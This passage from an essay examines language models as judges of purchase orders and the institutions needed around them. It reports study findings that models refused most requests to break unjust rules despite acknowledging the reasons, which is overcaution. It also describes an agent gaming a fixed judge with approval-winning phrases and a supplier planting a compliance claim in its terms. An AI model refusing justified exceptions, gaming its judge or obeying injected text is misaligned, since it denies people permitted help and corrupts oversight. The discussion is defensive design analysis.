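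*Blind Refusal* (2026) found a different mismatch between reasoning and behaviour. It tested 18 model configurations on requests for help in breaking rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or subject to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of 14,650 such requests. In 57.5% of cases, they engaged with the reason the rule shouldn't bind the user, but this didn't lead them to help. These percentages don't apply to judging an order, which is a different task from helping someone break a rule. But a model could recognise that a policy should have an exception for emergencies and still reject the emergency order.

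### Objections to a model as judge

Even a judge that is accurate today may change later. Nunes and colleagues had to change models between their studies because providers had retired some of the earlier ones. If J relies on a hosted model, the provider can in effect amend the purchasing policy by changing the model, without telling the finance department.

The department can prevent this by downloading an open-weight model and keeping the same copy. When it wants to upgrade, it can run the new model on old orders and have people examine the verdicts that change. If 2% of 10,000 verdicts change, checking those 200 at $5 each costs $1,000. This test can't show how the new model will judge orders that nobody has placed yet.

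An agent can also learn to exploit a fixed judge. If the purchasing agent is rewarded whenever J accepts an order, it can learn which phrases win approval, and might describe every purchase as urgent and standard in the industry. Hand-written rules fail under the same search for false acceptances, but here the agent can exploit J's response to language as well as gaps in the policy. Updating the model may remove some exploits, but it makes J's verdicts harder to predict.

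One defence is to keep the agent's own arguments out of the prompt and give J only the company's records. But the prompt must still include the supplier's terms, because they mention the renewal, and a supplier could add a sentence claiming that the order meets every customer's purchasing policy. It would be safer to ask the model narrower questions, such as whether the price rises after the first month and to what amount, and let explicit rules turn the answers into a verdict. An attacker would then have to make the model misreport a fact, which a person can check against the terms. However, J could again respond only to properties that somebody thought to ask about.

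The model's maker may have interests of its own. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests inevitably shape language models and make them unreliable arbiters of meaning. A finance department would have reason to worry if its AI judge ruled on an order for software from the company that trained the judge. *Value Alignment for Advanced Artificial Judicial Intelligence* treats an AI judge as a separate alignment problem that needs its own specification and assurance that the judge meets it. J, the purchasing agent's specification, therefore contains another system that somebody has to check.

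### Building the institutions around the judge

Courts have ways of controlling interpretation that don't depend on each judge being right. He et al. list several, including appeals, precedent, a hierarchy of laws and legislative records, and say that current alignment methods have nothing comparable. A company would have to build its own versions, but most of them are simple.

The department could publish the interpretive rules in J's prompt, for example that "price" includes all payments in the first year and that the narrower reading applies when a purchase can't be reversed. Employees could then predict more of the verdicts. These instructions need interpretation too, but the experiments with the five most disputed rules suggest that a well-chosen strategy can reduce disagreement if the department first tests it on each rule. The prompt could also list the orders the department had in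 mind when it wrote the policy.

Recorded decisions could bind the model as well as inform it. The program that applies precedents could run first and pass the model only the orders for which the program returns "?". The $30 cable would then get the same answer every time, regardless of the model's version or the request's wording.

An appeal requires a person with the authority to overturn J and enough time to read both J and a record of exactly what the model received. Employees will appeal when J rejects something they need. Nobody has a reason to appeal when J accepts the trial subscription, so the department would also have to send that person a sample of accepted orders.
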